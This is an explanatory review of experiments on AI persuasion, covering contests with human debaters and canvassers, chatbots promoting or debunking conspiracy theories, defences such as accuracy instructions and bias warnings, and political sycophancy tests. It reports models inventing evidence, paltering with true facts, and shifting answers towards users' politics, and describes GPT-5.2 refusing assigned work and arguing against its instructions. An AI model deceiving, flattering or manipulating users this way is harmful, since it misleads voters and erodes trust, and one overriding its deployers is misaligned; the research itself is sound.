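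The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results, however. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. In an analysis that included the restricted AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI that made the same number of claims, though the interval just includes zero (−0.1 to 3.0). Perhaps the debaters chose their facts better, or did more to connect them. The earlier comparison of college debaters with GPT-4o is consistent with this, since the students' evidence cards contained cause-and-effect reasoning far more often than GPT-4o's.

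In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI's lead over these conversations was 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, though, so those who told stories may have differed in other ways from those who cited facts.

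Listeners could not reliably tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. A persuader can therefore win a contest like this by listing many factual claims without making a sound case.

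Another experiment gave everyone the same arguments. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to move 838 Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. Some talked with GPT-4o, some talked with another participant who would earn $1 for persuading them, and some just read the list of arguments. All three approaches reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points, with no reliable difference between them. There was no untreated group, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, so persuasion may account for only part of the 10 points. This affects all three groups equally, so they can still be compared. The comparison suggests that a chatbot loses much of its advantage when people have the same arguments.

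In the contest with the debaters, the chat software made it hard for people to use what they had prepared. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for an answer. A real campaign worker could paste in a prepared paragraph with statistics already checked. The debaters had done eight hours of paid research, and they might have closed some of the gap if they could have pasted in replies written in advance. The researchers acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down, but they did not test a version without them.

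### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to act. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of 18 canvassers from the firm or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group had a non-political conversation first.

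People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's lead of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) arose because the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and donors in the Claude group gave about 13 pence more on average.

This result doesn't follow from the experiments on opinion. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations packed with information had been less effective at getting people to take political action. For the charity experiment, the researchers therefore told Claude to focus on one kind of fact, the concrete difference a donation would make. They gave the canvassers no such instruction, so the experiment compared a model using a strategy already known to work with professionals using their own methods.

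Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the study overstates this result, because giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The firm's own figures support the objection, since they average about £36.50 per donor. Participants had also just received the money from the researchers, and none had to enter a card number or commit to a monthly payment. Still, they gave up real money, which is better evidence than asking them whether they would. The experiment shows that AI can affect small, immediate decisions, but the charity was popular, and persuading someone to vote differently may be much harder.

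### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants back. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4).

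Some effect remained even after so long, which is evidence that people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But most of the AI's effect had faded, so a campaign would need to time its conversations carefully or repeat them, and the study did not test repetition. In the charity experiment, people received a new £1 about four and a half months later. Those who had talked with Claude gave no more than those who had talked with a canvasser, though the follow-up could have missed a difference too small for it to detect.

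### Speech instead of text

All of these contests took place in writing between strangers, which suits a chatbot. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but most people speak at about 150. The AI's 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say aloud, and a listener can't skim it. If the AI's lead depends on delivering more information in the same time, most of that lead should disappear in speech. Human persuaders may also benefit from their tone of voice or from being in the same room, although the researchers cite earlier work in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

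The existing studies of voice don't test this prediction, because none includes a human persuader. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, 24 people who spoke with a model changed their minds more than people in control conversations, but they could also read a transcript during the conversation. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents argued about political topics with 4,300 people by phone. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. Voices therefore prompt social judgements that text can avoid, and these could help or hurt a human speaker.

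### A second voice in the conversation

Each listener in the expert study heard one persuader, and nobody else was there to point out false claims or missing facts. In an election, the other side would usually answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding an opponent, using claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued that a claim was true or false, and was right about half of the time. In others, two advisers argued opposite sides. The 68 participants judged each claim before and after the arguments.

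The share of correct judgements went from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two. A lone adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the participant had started out right. In those sessions, only 49% of participants still had the right answer at the end.

Hearing both sides clearly helped people with mainstream views on COVID-19. For sceptics, the advantage over a single adviser was smaller and could be due to chance. The questions also had correct answers, so one of the two advisers was always arguing for the truth. On a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage, both advisers could cite accurate facts, and their effects might largely cancel out.

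A second speaker doesn't necessarily protect the listener, either. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 people in Japan talked with an AI persuader and a second AI agent that argued against it. The persuader seemed more convincing when the second agent eventually gave in than when it held out. Someone who controlled both agents could therefore stage a debate and have the opponent give in. None of these studies had an AI and a skilled human argue opposite sides before the same listener, which would be the closest test of a contest between a campaign with a chatbot and one with experienced staff.

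## Experiments on false claims, warnings and arguing back

In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, about half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up after a single AI adviser argued for the wrong one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether a chatbot is less persuasive when it argues for a false claim.

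Their four experiments involved 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Most participants sent only four or five messages, then rated their confidence again. An AI fact-checker with web search rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the chatbots that argued for a theory were usually promoting something false.

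The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o retrained to drop almost all its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The third added an instruction to be accurate, and the fourth tested newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow its instructions.

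| Chatbot | Rise in belief when promoting the theory (points) | Fall in belief when debunking it (points) | Share of claims false when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

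In the first two experiments, the truth had no detectable advantage over falsehood on average. The standard safeguards also made little difference, since GPT-4o with them tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without them.

These figures only compare people before and after the conversation. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

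Debunking did produce more large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But the scale could explain part of the gap, because the average starting rating was 55, which left more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could have risen by 40.

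### Trust in a chatbot that misleads

The false arguments did not seem to lower people's opinion of the chatbot. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation that promoted the theory, and by 0.37 after one that debunked it. People also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they had heard more that was new to them. They rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased.

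One reason may be that people had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them. The difference in trust is small, and in the second experiment it could be due to chance. The paper also reports it inconsistently. In one analysis, which combines all conversations where a chatbot followed its instructions, people rated the debunking chatbots higher, but the summary and discussion report the reverse.

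In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford expects people to trust models less if the models spread made-up facts. That may be right in the long run, but only if people find out. Participants in these experiments rated their trust before anyone told them about the made-up facts.

### Correcting the false claims

Everyone who had talked with a promoting chatbot received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o's invented evidence raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

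The false case may still have had some effect after it was corrected. People who had only heard the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about twice the drop among those who were misled first. In the second experiment, the gap was wider (12.9 points against 3.2). The comparison is not exact, because the correction rebutted particular claims while the debunking chatbot attacked the whole theory.

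The conditions for correcting people were also close to ideal. The correcting chatbot had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and it started within minutes. A voter misled by a campaign's chatbot would probably hear a correction days later, if at all, from someone who didn't know what the chatbot had said. Because the researchers corrected everyone straight away, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted otherwise.

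### Why an accuracy instruction helps, and where it stops

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion then raised belief by only 4.6 points (95% interval 2.5 to 6.6), while debunking still lowered it by 11.0 points (8.7 to 13.3).

Suppose, for example, that a rumour says a council let its library decay on purpose so that a developer could buy the site. A chatbot that is allowed to invent evidence can quote a leaked email in which the council leader orders staff to delay the repairs. If the chatbot has to be accurate, it can't use the email, which was the only direct evidence of a plot. It can still say that the council postponed the roof repairs three times, and that the developer bought the plot next door in the same year. Both statements may be true, but the chatbot leaves out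 that the council postponed repairs to all its buildings that year, and that the developer was buying land across the whole town.

The instruction applies to each claim separately, so it forbids invented evidence but does not require a fair account. This weakens the case for false theories most, because their best evidence usually has to be invented. A chatbot arguing against a false theory has less need to invent evidence. Only 4.5% of standard GPT-4o's debunking claims were false without the instruction, compared with 4.0% with it.

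Costello and colleagues found signs of "paltering", or misleading people with true statements, even without the accuracy instruction. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly as much as the average conversation.

The instruction also led GPT-4o not to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so the other 85% must have raised it by about 7.8 points to give the overall average of 4.6. The average increase in belief therefore fell from 11.9 points to 4.6 for two reasons, with weaker arguments accounting for roughly 4 points of the drop and the model changing sides for 3. The paper's discussion attributes the drop largely to the model changing sides, but these figures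 suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

The drop in false claims may only partly explain why the arguments became weaker. The most accurate conversations in the second experiment were persuasive without the instruction, so the instruction may also have made GPT-4o more hesitant or more likely to concede a point. The researchers also recruited participants for the two experiments separately instead of randomly assigning them to one or the other, and the average age was 59 in the second experiment and 48 in the third. They describe the instruction as a proof of concept, and the evidence supports no more than that.

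Of the three newer models in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini 3 Pro had the largest share and raised belief the least. Whether false claims themselves persuade is still unsettled, and this comparison only hints that a chatbot gains little from making more of them, since it covers three models that differ in many other ways.

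### A model that would not argue for falsehoods

GPT-5.2 had the same instructions as the other new models, including permission to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined outright in about 16%. The people it was supposed to convince became 14.0 points less confident in their theory. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false.

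This shows that a capable model can refuse such a request and still be good at debunking. Refusal depends on the developer, since Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied. It also does not extend to ordinary politics. In the American experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, GPT-5 argued for whichever side of a mainstream policy question the researchers gave it.

Refusal can also do harm when the model is wrong about what is false. The theories that people named included the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains in dispute. A model that treats every such theory as false, and argues against it without being asked, could talk people out of something true. GPT-5.2 also went against its instructions by arguing back, so whoever deployed it would not have got the chatbot they asked for.

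### What people would post

The fourth experiment found a much clearer advantage for truth in what people were willing to say in public. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it, though nobody posted anything.

After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When promoting the theory, Claude and Grok each increased the share who would post in favour by nearly 9 points, though these increases could be due to chance, and Gemini had no clear effect. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did.

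Beliefs had moved by similar amounts in both directions, so a difference in belief can't explain this. Debunking had the larger effect on posting even among people whose beliefs had not moved the chatbot's way. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If that's right, false persuasion by chatbots would spread less from person to person than you'd expect from the changes in belief. But votes are private, so people can still vote based on a false belief they never share.

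### A warning that the chatbot is biased

Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their opinions more in both directions, while frequent users changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference. If trust makes people more receptive to both true and false arguments, a warning that lowers trust should make both less persuasive.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested the effect on true claims. In December 2025 and early January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to persuade them of the consensus view among academic economists without making anything up. "Misconception" doesn't quite fit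 some of the six topics. For example, the belief that the government should cut spending when money is short, as a household does, is partly a view about what ought to happen.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly showed each person one of four screens:

- A blank waiting screen.
- A general notice that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it.
- A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the person opposed.
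- A similar warning that also described the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

People who saw the blank screen lowered their agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a 0 to 4 scale. The drop was 0.93 points for those who saw the third screen. For the fourth screen it was 0.86 points, 28% smaller than for the blank screen (95% interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34% of those who saw the blank screen gave it up entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. Both partisan warnings reduced the chatbot's effect significantly more than the general notice did, so suggesting that the chatbot was on the other side seems to matter more than suggesting that it might be wrong.

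The transcripts showed little sign that people stopped paying attention or dismissed the chatbot's evidence, as the researchers had expected they might. People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more. This fits the idea that the warning worked by making them defend their position, but the experiment randomly assigned only the warning, so it can't establish that arguing caused the effect.

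Republicans read that the model leaned left, and Democrats read that the same model leaned right. Both groups became harder to persuade, and the difference in the warning's effect between them could be due to chance. A warning like this evidently doesn't have to be accurate to work. The researchers used only real photographs and true facts about Altman but picked different ones for each party, which is close to the paltering that Costello and colleagues describe. A politician who dislikes chatbots' answers about trade deficits could use the same method.

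The chatbot in this experiment always argued for the expert consensus, so all the persuasion that the warning prevented was accurate. Nobody has shown that the warning would also protect people from a chatbot that lies. It may well do so, since people can't easily tell a lying chatbot from an accurate one, but for the same reason we should expect it to weaken true arguments too.

### Why people argue less with an AI

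*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking with an AI disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They were also more persuaded.

Tomaino and Jung's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone else's mind, so they argue when they think they have a chance of doing so, and they assume that an AI won't change its position. In their account, arguing also makes people harder to persuade, because with each rebuttal they look for another reason to keep their existing view. Similarly, most people in the timed debates by Salvi and colleagues moved towards the side they had just argued.

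Three variations of the experiment support this explanation. People argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a single message that people could not answer, which makes sense if the advantage comes from how people behave in a conversation. Tomaino gives the direction of each result but no effect sizes, so we can't tell how much arguing back protects people.

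*Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (Huang, Suri and Sénécal, 2025), a separate study of customers with complaints, also found that people consider an AI a poor target for persuasion. This belief is mistaken, since Bozdag (2026) points out in *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* that models do change their stated positions when argued with.

The wider evidence on whether people yield more to an AI than to a person is mixed. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, people moved further towards opponents they believed to be AI, as Reason reported. They formed that belief themselves, so those who took their opponent for an AI may have differed from the rest. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 955 participants to be told that the chatbot was either an AI or a human expert. Both groups lowered their confidence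 in unfounded beliefs by about the same amount.

The results of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* conflict more strongly with Tomaino and Jung's. People who thought they were talking with an AI found the conversation more threatening to their freedom and less neutral than people who thought they were talking with a human, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how much they argued. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes what appears to be the same experiment, by Ballot and colleagues with 554 participants, and reports that beliefs fell further when people thought their partner was human. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), a smaller study of debates, also found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved.

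The findings may conflict partly because the AI replaced different kinds of people. A person may argue with a stranger about morning exercise but defer to an expert on vaccines, and replacing that expert with an AI would not reduce the arguing. Tormala and Lu, whose work appears in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, offer a rival explanation for the cases where AI does better. They found people more receptive to opposing messages labeled as coming from an AI, because they thought an AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This advantage appeared in written messages, where Tomaino and Jung found none, although people can be receptive to a message without changing their minds.

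Arguing back can also make a chatbot argue more forcefully. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company. When they checked or questioned its answers, it often tried harder to persuade them. A user who challenges a false claim may get a longer and more confident defence of it.

### What each defence costs

These defences differ most in whether they can tell a true argument from a false one.

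| Defence | Effect on false persuasion | Effect on accurate persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy instruction | Rise in belief of 4.6 points instead of 11.9 | Fall in belief of 11.0 points instead of 12.9 |
| Refusal, as in GPT-5.2 | Belief fell by 14.0 points | Debunking still worked |
| Immediate correction | A rise of 13.6 points became a fall of 5.8 | Debunking survived a later check of its claims |
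| Warning of partisan bias | Not tested | 28% weaker |

The accuracy instruction seems to weaken debunking little, if at all. Costello and colleagues found no significant loss, and a rough calculation from their intervals puts the loss between zero and about 5 points. Even a 5-point loss in accurate persuasion would be smaller than the 7-point drop in false persuasion that the instruction produced.

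A warning is harder to justify. If it weakened true and false arguments by the same proportion, and both had been equally persuasive without it, it would bring people closer to the truth only where chatbots argued for falsehoods more often than for truths. Encouraging people to argue back probably has the same weakness, because the resistance that would protect them from a dishonest chatbot can also help them defend a mistaken view against an accurate one.

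However, listeners mostly can't apply the easier defences themselves. A campaign that wants to mislead voters will not instruct its chatbot to be accurate, and the retrained GPT-4o in the first experiment shows that someone with enough access can remove a model's safeguards. A listener can ask a second chatbot to check what the first one said, which is the closest option to the correction that worked so well in the experiments. But the second chatbot would not see the first one's hidden instructions, and if asked to check each claim, it could still miss facts that the first one left out.

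## Tests of whether models shift towards the user's politics

Models often change the political stance they express when a user names a party, voices an opinion or uses one side's vocabulary, even if the user offers no argument or evidence. A voter who asks a second chatbot to check a campaign's claims may therefore get an answer that depends on the voter's apparent politics.

To test whether a model shifts towards the user's politics, researchers ask it a political question plainly, ask again with one cue added, and compare the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used a one-sentence cue. They gave six models the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 agree-or-disagree statements, and scored each political answer from −2 (most left-wing) to +2 (most right-wing).

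One test measures how far a model's answers shift when the user states their politics. A model that disagrees with a statement such as "The rich pay too much tax" scores −1. The researchers then add a sentence before the statement: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." If the model now agrees, it scores +1, a shift of 2 points to the right. Averaged over the whole test, GPT-5 scored −1.07 without the sentence and +0.47 with it. That shift of 1.54 points is more than a third of the length of the scale. Four other models also crossed from left to right. GPT-4o moved in the same direction but stayed on the left, at −0.50.

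Claiming to be a progressive Democrat made much less difference than claiming to be a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel also used 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. When the user claimed neither identity, the models answered more like Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be conservative, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be progressive. The shift to the left was smaller partly because the models already answered like Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions, so they had little room to move further.

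Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason, that models may already assume the person asking is on the left. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, not far below the 87% when the asker claimed to be progressive. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, the left-wing lean that many studies have found in language models arises partly because models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be running the test. But the researchers acknowledge that a model's account of what the asker wants may not match whatever produces its answers.

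A simpler explanation for the shift to the right is that models may read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, whereas a model with a firm ideology should resist such an instruction. This doesn't settle the question, because if the sentence sends every model to roughly the same right-wing position, for whatever reason, the models that started furthest left will have moved the most.

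### Who the user is and what the user thinks

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the user's identity and the user's opinion separately. They started with 450 invented news items, each containing evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-paid workers' earnings go up by 20%, and 12% of small businesses move operations to nearby areas with lower wages. They asked 13 models to comment on each item in up to 200 words, under four conditions:

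- The model saw only the news item.
- The system prompt also described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups.
- The user also gave a left-wing or right-wing opinion on the item, without saying anything about themselves.
- The model received both the description and an opinion.

Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers subtracted the news item's own score.

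The description moved all 13 models towards the group's politics, even when the user expressed no opinion. The largest shifts were about 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. An opinion without a description also moved most models towards the user, but often not the same models. The table shows how far apart each model's comments were for right-wing and left-wing users. A negative number means the model moved away from the user's view.

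| | Gap when only identity varied (points) | Gap when only opinion varied (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across all 13 models, those more sensitive to the user's identity tended to be less sensitive to the user's opinion (correlation −0.76). The exact ranking is uncertain with so few models, but a test that varied only the user's opinion would have made Kimi look resistant to flattering its users, even though it was among the models most affected by identity.

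Both cues contain more than their names suggest. Each description is a full paragraph, and the one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" mentions strong support for Donald Trump and a preference for military strength over diplomacy. The system prompt also tells the model that it is writing an analysis for this user, which is close to an instruction to tailor the answer. The opinions use facts from the news item that suit one side. They add no new evidence, but a model might be responding to the emphasis on those facts as well as to the user's view.

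When a model received both cues, the user's identity and an opinion, the second added little. The combined shift averaged between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the shifts from each cue alone added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. In some cases the identity seemed to override the opinion. When a "Committed Conservative" gave a left-wing opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right.

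However, GPT-4.1 wrote these opinions in the voice of each group, and it didn't always argue the side it was given. One of the paper's examples is supposed to be a left-wing user's right-wing opinion on family leave, but it ends by calling for a right to paid leave. If some of the conservatives' "left-wing" opinions actually argued the right-wing side, the models may have been following the opinion after all.

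The size of the shifts also depends on judges that may give extreme scores too readily. In another of the paper's examples, Llama's comment on air quality rules for a conservative user raises concerns about the cost to small businesses, suggests "a more balanced approach" and proposes support for the firms affected. The judges gave this 8.5 out of 10, in the band for answers that explicitly put right-wing values first. When people rated 100 of the comments written with both cues, their scores correlated with the judges' at 0.63. The direction of the shifts is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

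### Loaded words and slanted premises

A user can also signal a political position without mentioning themselves, for example by writing "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of cue in ten models, on ten subjects in the United States, Britain and Australia. The cues were the choice of loaded terms in a question, a built-in premise that favoured one side, and a description of the user. The study rated each model's stance on a five-point scale.

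Changing the terms moved the average stance by 0.74 points, and changing the premise moved it by 1.14. Among the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, changing only the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons. The three closed models reversed in 4.2%, and nearly all of those reversals came from GPT-6 Luna. When it had to pick from a list of answers, GPT-6 Luna switched sides 20.9% of the time, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so less than 1% of the time. Developers can evidently mostly avoid this susceptibility to wording.

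The result for premises is harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, models rated their agreement with separate statements from each side. A model might agree both that immigration helps the economy and that it puts pressure on public services. Agreement is worth 4 points, but the researchers reverse the scale for the second statement, so the model scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second. That counts as a 2-point gap, although the two views are compatible. The test of loaded terms is easier to interpret because only the term changes, although "illegal" and "undocumented" don't mean quite the same thing.

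The user descriptions combined political ideology with race, gender, age and education. Calling the user liberal rather than conservative shifted the stance by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. The other four characteristics had small, inconsistent effects. This helps to explain what Fu and colleagues found, because their descriptions mixed demographic details with political views, and the political views probably caused most of the effect.

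### Two weeks of real conversations

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot by stating their politics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories instead of such introductions. For two weeks, 38 American students used the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, as they would normally use any chatbot. They sent an average of 90 messages each, mostly about coursework and everyday matters.

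The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one possible government policy on each of ten political topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. Each student saw two explanations per topic, one written with their chat history and one without. Without being told which was which, students used a four-point scale to rate how closely each explanation reflected their own views.

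The history made no detectable difference on average, but it did make one when it revealed the student's politics. The researchers also asked the models to describe each student's political views, and the students rated the descriptions for accuracy. Students whose views the model described very accurately found that the history brought the explanations closer to their views, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with students whose views the model declined to guess.

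These shifts are small, but nobody had told the models to use the information they had about the students. The students rated Claude's description as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%, so a model can often infer a user's politics from two weeks of ordinary chat. The evidence for mirroring is tentative. The same students judged both the descriptions and the explanations, and the analysis doesn't fully separate mirroring from the students' tendency to give high ratings. The students also rated the two explanations differently about half the time, but this could happen without mirroring, because the prompt asked for any one policy and a model's answer may cover a different policy each time by chance.

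### Where the shifts come from

Researchers most often say that models tend to agree with users because of training on human preferences. In this part of post-training, people compare replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer replies that agree with them, the model should learn to agree. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took three public collections of such comparisons and measured which reply in each comparison did more to validate what the user had said.

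The preferred reply was usually no more validating than the other one. But it was more validating more often than it was less validating, by 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons (including ties) in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. For moral claims that the researchers judged invalid, the margin rose to 23.4 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. For the same kind of claim in a collection designed to capture diverse values, the preferred reply was more often the less validating one, by 2.3 points. Preference data can therefore reward flattery, but this depends on who compares the replies and what they think their task is. The researchers didn't train any models on the data, so they couldn't show how much the preference affects a model's behaviour.

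Developers also use AI judges to reward replies during training, and telling a judge to reward kindness can lead it to reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model separately on criteria for each of 20 such values and on criteria that favoured the opposite of each. Training for the values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they expected this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, training for some increased agreement and training for others reduced it. Rewarding certain values can therefore increase inappropriate agreement, but nobody has shown that this explains the behaviour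 of deployed chatbots.

The evidence of an effect is stronger for personal information supplied during the conversation, such as a stored profile of the user. In the same study, 14 models answered identical questions with and without a short description of the user. The description raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to extra text. When a long conversation about maths and science came between the description and the question, the effect fell to 3.9 points.

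Most of these questions weren't about policy, and the researchers had written each one to encourage a model to agree with that particular user. Jain and colleagues also found that profiles made several models more agreeable, but they tested this only on personal advice. The evidence that stored information matters for politics comes from the small shifts in the students' ratings and from experiments with invented users.

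None of this explains why loaded words have an effect. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training text which words go with which positions, but their experiment couldn't test this. A test would need to give a model the same cues before and after each stage of training. Tam made this kind of comparison with Llama before and after post-training, but used unfinished sentences instead of questions from different users.

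Giving a model a political identity doesn't seem to help it resist a user's influence. Fu and colleagues told five models to play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character. The character changed the models' starting positions but had almost no effect on how far a user could move them.

### Adapting to a user or deferring to one

An automated judge that scores the overall slant of a reply could count both adapting to a user's circumstances and deferring to their politics as a political shift. If a wheelchair user asks a chatbot whether she should support closing the high street to cars, and it begins with the effect on disabled parking, it has adapted its answer to her, and few people would object. The judge could still count this as a shift, because the loss of parking spaces is also an argument against the closure. If the chatbot tells a Green voter that the closure is a good idea and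 a Conservative voter that it is a bad one, it has deferred to both of them.

Isley and colleagues, who showed that several sycophancy tests penalise a receptive tone, measured deference separately. They described the same personal quarrel to a model twice, once from the user's point of view and once in the neutral third person, and checked whether the model blamed the user less in the first version. On their scale, 0.5 means the point of view made no overall difference, and higher scores mean more deference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, although their replies were all more receptive than the average human reply.

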